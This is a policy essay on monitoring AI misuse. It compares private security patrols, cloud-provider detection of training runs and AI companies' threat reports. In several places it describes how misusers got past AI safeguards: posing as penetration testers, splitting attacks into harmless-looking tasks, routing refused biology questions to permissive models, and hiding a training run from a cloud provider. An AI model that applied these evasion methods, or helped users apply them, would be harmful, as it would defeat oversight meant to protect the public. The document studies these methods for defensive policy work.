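A patrol that just pushes crime into the next street helps only the people who pay for it. Comparing crime on either side of a patrol's border can make this displacement look like success, because a robber who crosses the street to avoid the police lowers the count on one side and raises it on the other.

Cook and MacDonald looked for such displacement in 243 neighbourhoods next to the Los Angeles districts and found no rise in crime. They also cite a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention in particular places, in which nearby areas were about as likely to become safer as more dangerous. But *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in Bogotá that randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled policing, better municipal services, both or neither. The treated streets became safer,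 but intensive policing appeared to push property crime onto nearby streets, and the spillovers outweighed the direct gains. These were public police, so public patrols can displace crime too. Ariel and colleagues did not measure crime outside the stations, so the railway trial cannot show whether crime moved elsewhere.

Cook and MacDonald point out that people tend to buy too much protection when it displaces crime, because some of the crime they avoid falls on their neighbours instead. By the same reasoning, AI companies may spend too little on monitoring overall and still put too much of that spending into measures that only send dangerous users to a rival.

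But displacement does not always cancel the benefit. Cook and MacDonald argue that when the most lucrative targets are well guarded, crime is less profitable, even for criminals who switch to other targets. Similarly, if monitoring drives a plotter from the most capable AI model to a weaker one, the plotter gets worse help, at least until the weaker models catch up.

### What carries over to AI monitoring

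The studies support the claim that private staff can reduce crime, at least where crime is common and the staff are easy to see. AI providers may also be able to reduce frequent offences such as fraud. The studies provide much less evidence about whether providers could stop someone planning a mass poisoning.

Guards work largely by being seen. Users can't see a classifier that scans their requests, and its makers have good reason to keep the details secret. A provider might still deter misuse by announcing that it monitors users without explaining how. Its monitoring would then be unpredictable, an advantage that Ariel and colleagues attribute to the railway guards. But unlike a bicycle thief, who has to go where the bicycles are, a plotter who fears monitoring can avoid it by running an open-weight model at home.

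The offences also differ. Nearly half the crime at the railway target locations took place in cycle sheds. A thief who sees a guard there can easily give up and try again another day. Someone planning a biological attack may have spent months on it and be willing to spend longer getting around an obstacle. They may even learn from a refusal or a ban which questions to disguise.

The small number of attacks would make AI monitoring even harder to evaluate. The stations in the trial recorded about 1,800 victim-reported crimes in six months, and the effect across whole stations was still difficult to distinguish from chance. Suppose that AI-enabled attacks would happen on average once a decade without monitoring, and that monitoring halves the rate. If attacks occur independently, the chance of a decade with none is e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%, without monitoring and e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 61%, with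 it. Ten years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the monitoring worked. Even an evaluator who knew the rate without monitoring would need about 200 years of records to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

Guards also depend on the police. Ariel and colleagues note that an officer is usually nearby at British stations to make an arrest, and Fabbri and Klick blame the failure in Oakland on the guards' inability to do anything except call the police. Once an AI provider has detected a plot and closed the account, it too can do little except call the police. Ariel and colleagues expect private security to handle "low policing", meaning ordinary street crime and disorder, and the public police to keep "high policing", which includes terrorism. Catastrophic misuse of AI belongs under high policing.

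These trials do not show that a state agency would be better at spotting a dangerous conversation. Ariel and colleagues did not compare guards with police officers doing the same job. The campus forces had larger and apparently longer-lasting effects than the unarmed patrol in Oakland, which fits the idea that the power to arrest matters. But the studies used different methods in different places, and the power to arrest does not help anyone recognize a dangerous conversation in a chat log.

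Crime figures also don't show whether guards treat people fairly. The railway, Oakland, Swedish and Los Angeles studies counted crimes or arrests, not innocent people whom guards questioned or told to leave. A homeless man whom a guard moves on without calling the police appears in neither count, so the 32% fall in police arrests in the Los Angeles business districts doesn't necessarily mean that control there became gentler. Chrysoulakis and colleagues note that most research on private guards deals with their legitimacy and their encounters with citizens, and often stresses the harm they do. A provider could similarly reduce fraud by banning thousands of innocent customers, and the fraud statistics alone would make this look like a success.

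## Engineering studies of what cloud companies can detect

A cloud company that rents out chips has to work out what a customer is doing from bills, measurements of its own machines and network traffic. Most research on how well it could do this concerns developers who might train a powerful model without telling the authorities, rather than people who misuse an existing model.

### Four roles for cloud companies

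Heim and colleagues want governments to use compute providers as intermediaries, much as aviation law makes airlines check passengers' identities and turn some of them away. They describe four roles:

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Protect models and data from theft and attack | Adequate against opportunists, but not against state-backed hackers |
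| Keeping records | Store who rented which machines, and for how long | Already routine |
| Verifying customers | Check who customers are and whether their work matches what they declared | Likely for identities and very large tasks; finer details would require access to code or data |
| Enforcing rules | Slow down, limit or cut off access | Easy for a whole account; blocking one particular model would require access to code or data |

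Records would be most useful after an attack, when investigators could use them to trace who had trained or run the model involved. Heim and colleagues would let providers keep most of this information private unless the law required disclosure or the providers found a violation. Companies would do most of the monitoring under rules written by the state.

These ratings are based on technical papers, providers' privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers. Heim and colleagues did not test a monitoring system in a working cloud.

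### Checking identities

To verify a customer's identity, a provider can use their name, billing address, payment card, device details and internet address, and sometimes a government document. Providers already collect much of this, but customers can fake a lot of it, and AI tools can now produce convincing pictures of identity cards. A company can also conceal its identity by using a shell company, so the provider has to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer.

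Very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so a provider could afford to investigate each of them thoroughly, for instance by commissioning intelligence reports on the owners, as banks do for risky clients. It could not do the same for everyone who rents a single machine. A provider also learns little about customers' intent by verifying their identities, since a laboratory worker planning an attack may have valid identity documents.

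### Telling training from use

Workload classification means working out what kind of task a customer is running. Training a leading model typically keeps tens of thousands of linked chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The machines exchange data with each other in regular patterns but send little to the internet. A model in use constantly receives questions and sends back answers. Without reading the customer's code or data, a provider can look for these differences in the hardware the customer orders, its power consumption, chip activity and network traffic.

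Researchers have tested classifiers on measurements from more than 3,000 AI-chip workloads on a computing cluster at MIT. The classifiers were 95% accurate at distinguishing ten AI model designs, which is a different task from distinguishing training from use. Heim and colleagues also doubt that the result would hold in a commercial cloud. Researchers ran most of the test workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware and probably with more uniform software than real customers use.

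Even 5% may be too high an error rate if the provider reports what it finds to a regulator. Suppose a cloud runs 1,000 large workloads, ten of which are undeclared training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. It will catch nine or ten of the training runs but also flag about 50 innocent workloads. About five in six of its alarms will be false because the base rate of undeclared training is only 1%. A provider could still call 60 corporate customers and ask what they were doing. Following up alarms about millions of individual users would be much harder.

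A developer could also disguise a training run, for example by using unusual number formats or leaving some of the chips' memory idle. This would waste computing power, which is expensive when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. The developer could instead split the run between several cloud providers so that none of them sees all of it. Heim and colleagues think that a reporting threshold just above the largest existing models would make this impractical. The next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing, so a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold at each. This argument does not apply to a model that is dangerous but no larger than its predecessors.

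### Adding up the computing

Computing accounting estimates how much work a customer's chips have done:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve in practice. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

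Suppose that a customer rents 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and utilisation is 34%:

60,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>

The customer passes the threshold after about 57 days. Heim and colleagues give the same number of chips, utilisation and time as an example of reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which implies a slower chip. If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about 38,000 would be enough in the same time. A regulator therefore has to specify which peak speed providers should use, especially as a chip's speed depends on the number format.

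Bills show how many chips the customer rented and for how long, but not how much of the chips' capacity the customer used, so billing data alone give only an upper limit on the number of operations. At full utilisation, the same rental could have produced 4.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and at 20% it would have stayed just under the threshold. Counters inside the chips and power readings can narrow the range, although power use does not rise in strict proportion to computing.

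Even an exact total may not show whether the customer had to report anything. The 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could have gone into one model above the threshold or two models below it. The provider also has to classify the workloads to tell these cases apart.

### A know-your-customer scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that providers check customers' identities and track how much computing they use. The scheme, adapted from banking, would cover only customers who used at least as much computing as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

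A company would have to supply its registration documents, the names of its directors and owners, and a general description of its plans. The provider would check these details against government registers and watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose. It would report customers who matched a government list of warning signs, such as unclear funding or a request for far more computing power than leading models needed. A new unit in the US Commerce Department would run the scheme and could fine providers that ignored it.

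Egan and Heim expected the scheme to affect only a few developers at first. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, and they thought most customers would be either far below the threshold or well above it.

They acknowledge that this would miss some dangerous models, since specialised models that needed little computing had already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons. But a threshold low enough to include every model would burden industry and produce too much information to be useful. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, less than a thousandth of the US reporting threshold. A limit strict enough to stop a harmful model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

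### Misuse of a finished model

Even a perfect record of training runs would not show who later misuses a model. The customer who trains the model is usually a well-known company that would pass any identity check, while the person planning an attack is one of the model's later users. Egan and Heim's scheme excludes the use of finished models.

By a rough calculation, such a person needs little computing power. A model that uses 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training, needs roughly 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations to produce one fragment of a word. A long conversation about a virus, in which the model wrote 10,000 fragments, would take about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, which one H100 at full speed could do in two seconds. The training run in the earlier example used about 80 billion times as many operations.

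Training also determines less of what AI can do than it once did. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, examine ways to improve AI without a better underlying model. A user can let a model compute for longer before it answers, connect it to software tools, or combine it with restricted data. With one technique that uses longer computation, a model with about 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Developers cannot foresee all these improvements when they test a model before release, and a regulator who looked only at training runs would miss them.

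Because some of the gains require extra computing during use, Goemans and colleagues consider whether cloud companies could monitor that computing instead. The companies could check customers' identities, scan some customers' content automatically, or look for unusual surges in computing. A surge might indicate that someone is searching large amounts of software for security flaws, but such searches may become too common to stand out. Goemans and colleagues think these methods look most promising in combination. If a classifier flagged a customer's text during a surge, the company might be justified in reading selected logs, unless the work fitted the business of a customer it had already verified. This would work better for detecting hacking than for detecting questions about pathogens, which need not cause a surge.

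Goemans and colleagues conclude that cloud monitoring could be useful but faces "major hurdles", and that nobody has investigated its commercial, technical and legal feasibility in depth. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company owns one of the largest cloud businesses. They know the industry well, but their employer would have to pay part of the cost of any duty to monitor.

### Confidential computing and customer-held keys

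Cloud companies have deliberately limited what they can see, and they advertise these limits as a feature. A hospital or a bank may refuse to use a cloud whose staff could read its files.

Customer-held keys protect stored data. The cloud provider keeps an encrypted copy and can unlock it only through the customer's key server. The customer can refuse, even if a government has ordered the provider to hand over the files. But most software cannot work on encrypted data, so the customer has to unlock a file for processing. Its contents are then readable in the machine's memory, where the cloud operator could in principle inspect them.

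Confidential computing handles a customer's data in a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which isolates the data from the cloud operator's own software. The chip issues a signed statement of which program is running, so the customer can check the program before sending the key to decrypt the data. Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have this feature. The cloud company can still count the chips and measure their power use and network traffic, but it cannot scan the text.

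Heim and colleagues think the same technology could help regulators. A developer could prove that it had run a particular safety test, or had left certain data out of training, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. A law could require such proof from the few developers who rent thousands of chips. Requiring it from everyone who rents a single machine would be much harder, and one machine may be all that a plotter with an open-weight model needs.

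### The proposed US rule and its successors

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies and the foreign firms that resell their services. These businesses would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, and report foreign customers who trained very large models. The government could also order them to restrict service to an account, or to a whole country, over a pattern of malicious hacking.

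The identity checks date back to an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reports on AI training date back to President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump repealed in January 2025. Curl and Rozenshtein still described the identity checks as "in flux" in March 2026.

The rule would have done little to stop an individual from misusing AI, because it did not cover American customers or require providers to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might later misuse. The US National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee had already criticised identity checks on all foreign customers, arguing that they would not work against hackers, would intrude on privacy and would make American clouds less competitive.

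Congress has since concentrated on China's access to chips. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips, but cloud companies have assumed for nearly twenty years that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let the government extend those controls to remote use that could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains.

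The US House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). It was still going through Congress on 30 July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The research institute IAPS supports the bill's aim but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

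A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Two House members introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill might reassure companies that fear legal trouble for reporting, but each company would still decide when to report.

### Whether clouds should carry the duty

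A principle of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, places responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively. Cloud companies are an attractive choice in some ways because there are few large ones, each serves many developers, they already measure use for billing, and they can cut off a customer immediately.

Curl and Rozenshtein suggest, however, that for deliberate misuse the principle may place responsibility on the end user, who chooses to do the harm. But the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing. They also point out that controls on computing become more valuable when the law cannot easily reach the wrongdoer.

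Who can most easily prevent harm depends on the type of misuse. For a secret training run, it is probably the cloud provider, which already has most of the relevant data. For a dangerous question to a finished model, it is the company that runs the model, because it already processes the text. That company may be a cloud provider that sells ready-made models, but not one that only rents out bare machines.

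Some cloud companies also have a stake in the developers they would be checking. Google trains its own models, Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI, and Amazon has close financial ties to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain from rapid progress. They recommend outside scrutiny, including spot checks and a whistleblower scheme, and raise the possibility of licensing cloud companies.

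Opponents object that detailed tracking could expose trade secrets such as training methods. Officials who can cut off computing could also use that power against companies the government dislikes. Foreign customers have further reasons for distrust. In 2022 the US government used a foreign-intelligence law to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts, and the European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Compulsory monitoring may also face constitutional objections in the US.

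Heim and colleagues reply that cloud providers would monitor only a few large companies, and that privacy law protects individuals more strictly than companies. This is a good answer as long as providers only count chips and check corporate identities, but it would fail if governments told them to scan content, because providers would be reading what ordinary people write.

Regulation could also reduce competition, because small clouds would find compliance harder to afford than the largest ones. Strict American rules might drive customers abroad or encourage other countries to build their own clouds. Clouds would have to share information to catch a customer who splits a training run between them, but antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance or legal protection for such sharing, and note that US authorities have already accepted the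 exchange of information about cyber threats. Clouds could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

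## What AI companies' own records show

Some AI companies publish their rules, test results for their filters, and accounts of offenders they have caught. Most of the published detail on biological weapons comes from Anthropic, which believed in September 2026 that no other company had released evidence of AI misuse in this area.

### From the rules to a ban

Monitoring starts with an acceptable use policy, the list of things customers agree not to do. Anthropic's policy prohibits designing weapons, and the version archived in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to block or change a model's answers to requests that break the rules. Anthropic also bars users in countries where it does not offer its service, which lets it ban people there even when it cannot establish their intentions.

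Classifiers then check requests automatically, more or less as they arrive, but a capable offender rarely asks for everything at once. One Iranian operator spread the work of building spying tools across accounts in the names of 16 organisations and split it into harmless-looking web-development jobs. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the operator divided the work into smaller sessions.

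Companies therefore also look for patterns across conversations and accounts. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps. The studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, so nobody could have recognised the fraud from one conversation. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 real people.

Human investigators take over when automatic systems flag something serious. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to find mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where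 Anthropic does not sell it. The company banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay network, and informed government authorities and other AI companies.

The operator returned within days. The developer then programmed the platform to send more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. The classifier had blocked every request connected with the grant application, and the investigators had uncovered the network behind it, but the scientists kept their access to Claude for other work.

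They kept their access to Claude partly through zero data retention, which exempts some business customers from data storage. The platform used a service with this exemption to hide its users' text, and they continued to reach Claude through partners with the same exemption. A classifier can still block a request under zero data retention, but investigators cannot later read what a suspect asked. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to offer advanced biology capabilities safely.

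Selling a model through another company's cloud creates a similar gap. Amazon stores and reviews Claude Fable traffic on its own cloud, so if a plotter has one account there and another at Anthropic, neither company has all the text. Other checks may not cover traffic on another company's cloud either. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) describes scanning for child-abuse images only on the company's "first-party services", meaning those it runs itself.

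Reports from the public cannot fill these gaps. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automatic detection and user reports. User reports help with content that other people see, such as a threatening post on social media. But nobody else reads a plotter's conversation with an AI model, so companies must rely almost entirely on automatic detection to find it.

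### How accurate the filters are

Anthropic's main filters against weapons-related requests are called Constitutional Classifiers because the company trains them on a written list of what is and is not allowed. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic published results for the first version in 2025, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a second.

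| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Blocked 95.6% of test jailbreaks; the model alone blocked 14% | No attack got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions in over 1,700 hours of attempts |
| False refusals | An extra 0.38% of harmless requests | 0.05% of customers' traffic |
| Computing cost | 23.7% more than running the model alone | One-fortieth of the cost of a baseline filter that reads every exchange |

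The second version needs less computing power because it works in two stages. A simple program called a linear probe reads the model's internal activity while the model writes an answer, which takes almost no computing power. According to a summary by the United Nations University, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and only those go to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

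The detection results come from tests that used requests already known to be dangerous, so they don't measure the share of real plotters whom the filters stop. The filters would also pass the eight-question test if an attack worked on seven of the questions, even though a plotter might need an answer to only one.

Filters also let through whatever their designers decided to allow. Anthropic's biological classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Two of the company's published cases involved scientists who used Claude to redesign toxins or to catalogue venoms, some of which act on the same targets as painkillers while others cause paralysis. The classifier let most of this work proceed, as Anthropic had intended. The company concluded that no classifier can reliably distinguish a drug developer from a weapon maker in such technical fields,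 and that it should offer the most advanced biology capabilities only to users it has vetted.

The false-refusal rate of 0.05% applies to each exchange rather than each user. If errors were random, someone who had 1,000 exchanges with a model in a year would have a 39% chance of at least one false refusal (1 − 0.9995<sup>1,000</sup>). The errors probably mostly affect people such as virologists, whose work involves asking about dangerous subjects. Most of them can rephrase a question and carry on. A mistaken ban or police visit does much more harm, so a filter accurate enough for blocking answers may be far too inaccurate for deciding whom to report.

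### Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an AI service has a billion users, 100 of whom are dangerous. Its filter catches 99% of the dangerous users and flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. A second review of the flagged users then keeps 90% of the dangerous ones and clears 99% of the innocent ones.

| Stage | Dangerous users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flagged users who are dangerous |
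|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 99 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Second review | About 89 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 113 |

Almost all flagged users are innocent because innocent users outnumber dangerous ones by ten million to one. A filter that caught every dangerous user would add just one true case to the list, while halving the false-positive rate would remove half a million innocent people from it.

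The company could probably staff the second review. At ten minutes per case, it would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 93 people. But if the company then reported everyone still on the list to the police, more than 99% of those investigated would be innocent. A third review as accurate as the second would leave about 100 innocent users and 80 of the 100 plotters, and the process would have missed the other 20. The company's referral threshold, the level of concern at which it reports a user, therefore determines how many innocent people it exposes to investigation and how many plotters it fails to report.

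These figures are optimistic because they assume each review makes its mistakes independently. A vaccine researcher whose questions trigger the filter may alarm the human reviewer for the same reasons, and a plotter with a convincing cover story may get past both. The number of dangerous users is also a guess. If there were only ten, the second review would leave about nine of them among the same 10,000 innocent people.

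A state agency that read the same text with the same tools would face the same problem. It could do better only by adding information the company lacks, such as a suspect's purchases of laboratory equipment or records from earlier investigations. The company, however, may know that a flagged customer is a verified vaccine laboratory.

### What the threat reports disclose

AI companies publish threat reports about people they catch misusing their models. The best-known case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including government agencies and chemical manufacturers, and broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

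The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They then divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though it sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the attack. Over the next ten days, it traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and contacted the authorities and affected organisations.

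Stopping a spying campaign after a few break-ins still limits the damage. With a biological weapon, the plotter might get all the help they need before anyone outside could notice harm, so the time to detection matters much more. Anthropic did not say when the Chinese operation began, which makes it impossible to work out how long the company took to notice it. Its published cases contain only partial information on timing:

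| Operation | Timing | What the users had done |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese spying campaign | Start undisclosed; ten days from detection to full investigation | Broken into a handful of organisations |
| Data thieves with a stolen access key | Used the key for about three weeks | Compromised a French retail chain, among other attacks |
| Bird-flu researcher in an unsupported region | Used Claude for several weeks | Exchanged thousands of messages about planned experiments |
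| Russian developers of a drone swarm | Began in mid-May 2026; Anthropic stopped them by the end of August | Loaded their software onto real circuit boards |

A rocket-building group in Yemen got further. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group still used Claude to help write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

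OpenAI's recent reports deal largely with propaganda. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, announced that the company had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Iranians invented seven Western journalists and used nearly 100 articles (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026), so their operation had probably been running for some time before the ban.

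These cases show that companies can find things governments would struggle to discover. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and that the case exposed campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. One of the toxin researchers in Anthropic's report wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and asked it to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague. A spy agency might need years to obtain documents like these, which the AI companies already had.

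However, no single company sees everything. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different AI models at different points in their work. The dating-app studio used one company's model for conversation and others for pictures and suggested replies, so Anthropic passed its findings to the other developers. Anthropic also mentions a 2026 Google threat report on attempts to copy models by training new ones on their answers. This copying can give people a capable model without the original's safeguards.

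### Choosing who may use the most capable models

A company can also prevent misuse by limiting who gets access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but considered it too good at finding software flaws for general release, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, which would use the model to secure their software.

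This was in effect a private licensing system. Anthropic decided how dangerous the model was, set the conditions and judged who met them. Outsiders could check some of its reasoning. For example, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

Restricted access makes monitoring much easier. A filter that wrongly flags a million people among a billion users would wrongly flag only ten among 10,000, few enough to investigate each one thoroughly. The company can also check identities and institutions before it grants access. But a private licensing system may favour large, well-known organisations over a small hospital or a university in a poor country, and those it excludes may have nobody independent to complain to.

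In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a similar model, to the public. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had added filters that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the safeguards send some requests to a weaker model instead. If the filter wrongly flags a scientist's request, the scientist still gets an answer, though a less expert one, so the company can make the filter more sensitive without harming innocent users as much.

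The bird-flu researcher's case gives some idea of what such restrictions achieve. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the most dangerous work, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. By Anthropic's own estimate, these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The protection will shrink if Anthropic improves its weaker models without strengthening their filters.

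On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A jailbreak had prompted the order. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic already knew about that technique, so the figure does not predict how well the classifier will block new ones. The order probably gave the company a strong reason to fix the flaw quickly, but it also treated every foreign user as a risk.

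In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

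The pause is evidence that a company will sometimes put safety before sales. It delayed some product launches and was announced less than two weeks after Anthropic listed on the stock market, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But Anthropic set the standard, judged that its own filters fell short and can end the pause when it likes. Its decision also does not commit its rivals to anything. Amodei argues for binding rules too, and his proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) include risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies.

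### Misses, wrongful bans and unpublished cases

No company can count the plots it failed to notice. Tests on known types of dangerous request give some idea of how often a filter misses them, but they cannot include a method nobody at the company has thought of. A later attack or arrest might reveal a missed plot, but if the plotter gives up or fails for other reasons, nobody may ever find out.

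Ban totals are also a poor measure of danger. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The total includes every kind of breach, from using Claude in an unsupported country to designing missiles. Much of the increase may come from services that resell access to Claude, since they create thousands of fake accounts. The company's figures for specific kinds of misuse are far smaller. For one study of hacking, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse over a year.

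Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. Users appealed 398,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 of them, or about 11%. A year earlier it overturned about 1,000 of 35,000, or 3%. The company may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them. If the bans that users did not appeal were wrong as often as those they did, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. The real number is probably much lower, because few people bother to appeal the ban of a fake account. But some innocent users never appeal, and Anthropic's own staff decide the appeals.

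The records contain even less information about referrals. Alongside its ban totals, Anthropic publishes the number of reports it sent to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation, which was 15,079 in the first half of 2026. It publishes no matching figure for people it reported to the authorities over weapons, and the ban totals don't show how many banned users a government later investigated or cleared.

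The published cases are not a representative sample either. Anthropic calls them its "most notable and novel" rather than typical misuse. All five biological cases involved people who had evaded its regional restrictions, and the company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In three of those cases, Anthropic either cites the regional rule as the reason for the ban or traces the account to a network it had already banned. The cases are therefore little evidence of how it would treat similar research by a scientist in Boston, or whether it would notice a lone attacker there.

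Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is useful but limited evidence of how much innocent work appears alongside the worrying cases, because the search covered a group that already seemed suspicious.

The company withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot check the account. The National (2026) quoted a critic who complained that the media repeat such unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. A company may also have a commercial reason to publish a frightening case, since a model that worries weapons experts will sound powerful to customers.

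Amodei acknowledged part of the problem in September 2026. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The company has since given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. To find wrongful bans or missed plots, such evaluators would also need the records of individual investigations and permission to publish their findings.

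## Statistics from anti-money-laundering work

AI companies publish almost nothing about what the authorities do with the users they report. Banks have reported suspicious customers to governments for decades, on a far larger scale, so auditors and economists have been able to study the results. The banks' reports are meant to expose terrorist funding and money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as legal income).

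### How banks became monitors

In 1970 the US Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, which made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report cash transactions above $10,000. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, describe how Congress kept adding duties and rarely removed any. Congress made money laundering a crime in 1986, mainly to fight the drug trade. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required banks to investigate who their customers were, a duty banks had successfully opposed before. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, promotes similar rules abroad, and almost every country now makes banks report suspicious transactions.

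Suppose a restaurant owner opens a business account. The bank starts with a know-your-customer check, in which it verifies her identity, finds out who owns the company and estimates the risk of crime. Software then monitors the account. If she deposits $9,500 in cash on four days running, the software raises an alert, because criminals often split large sums to stay below the $10,000 limit. An analyst reviews the alert and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a festival that filled the restaurant that week. If there is none, the bank files a suspicious activity report. American banks must do so for suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

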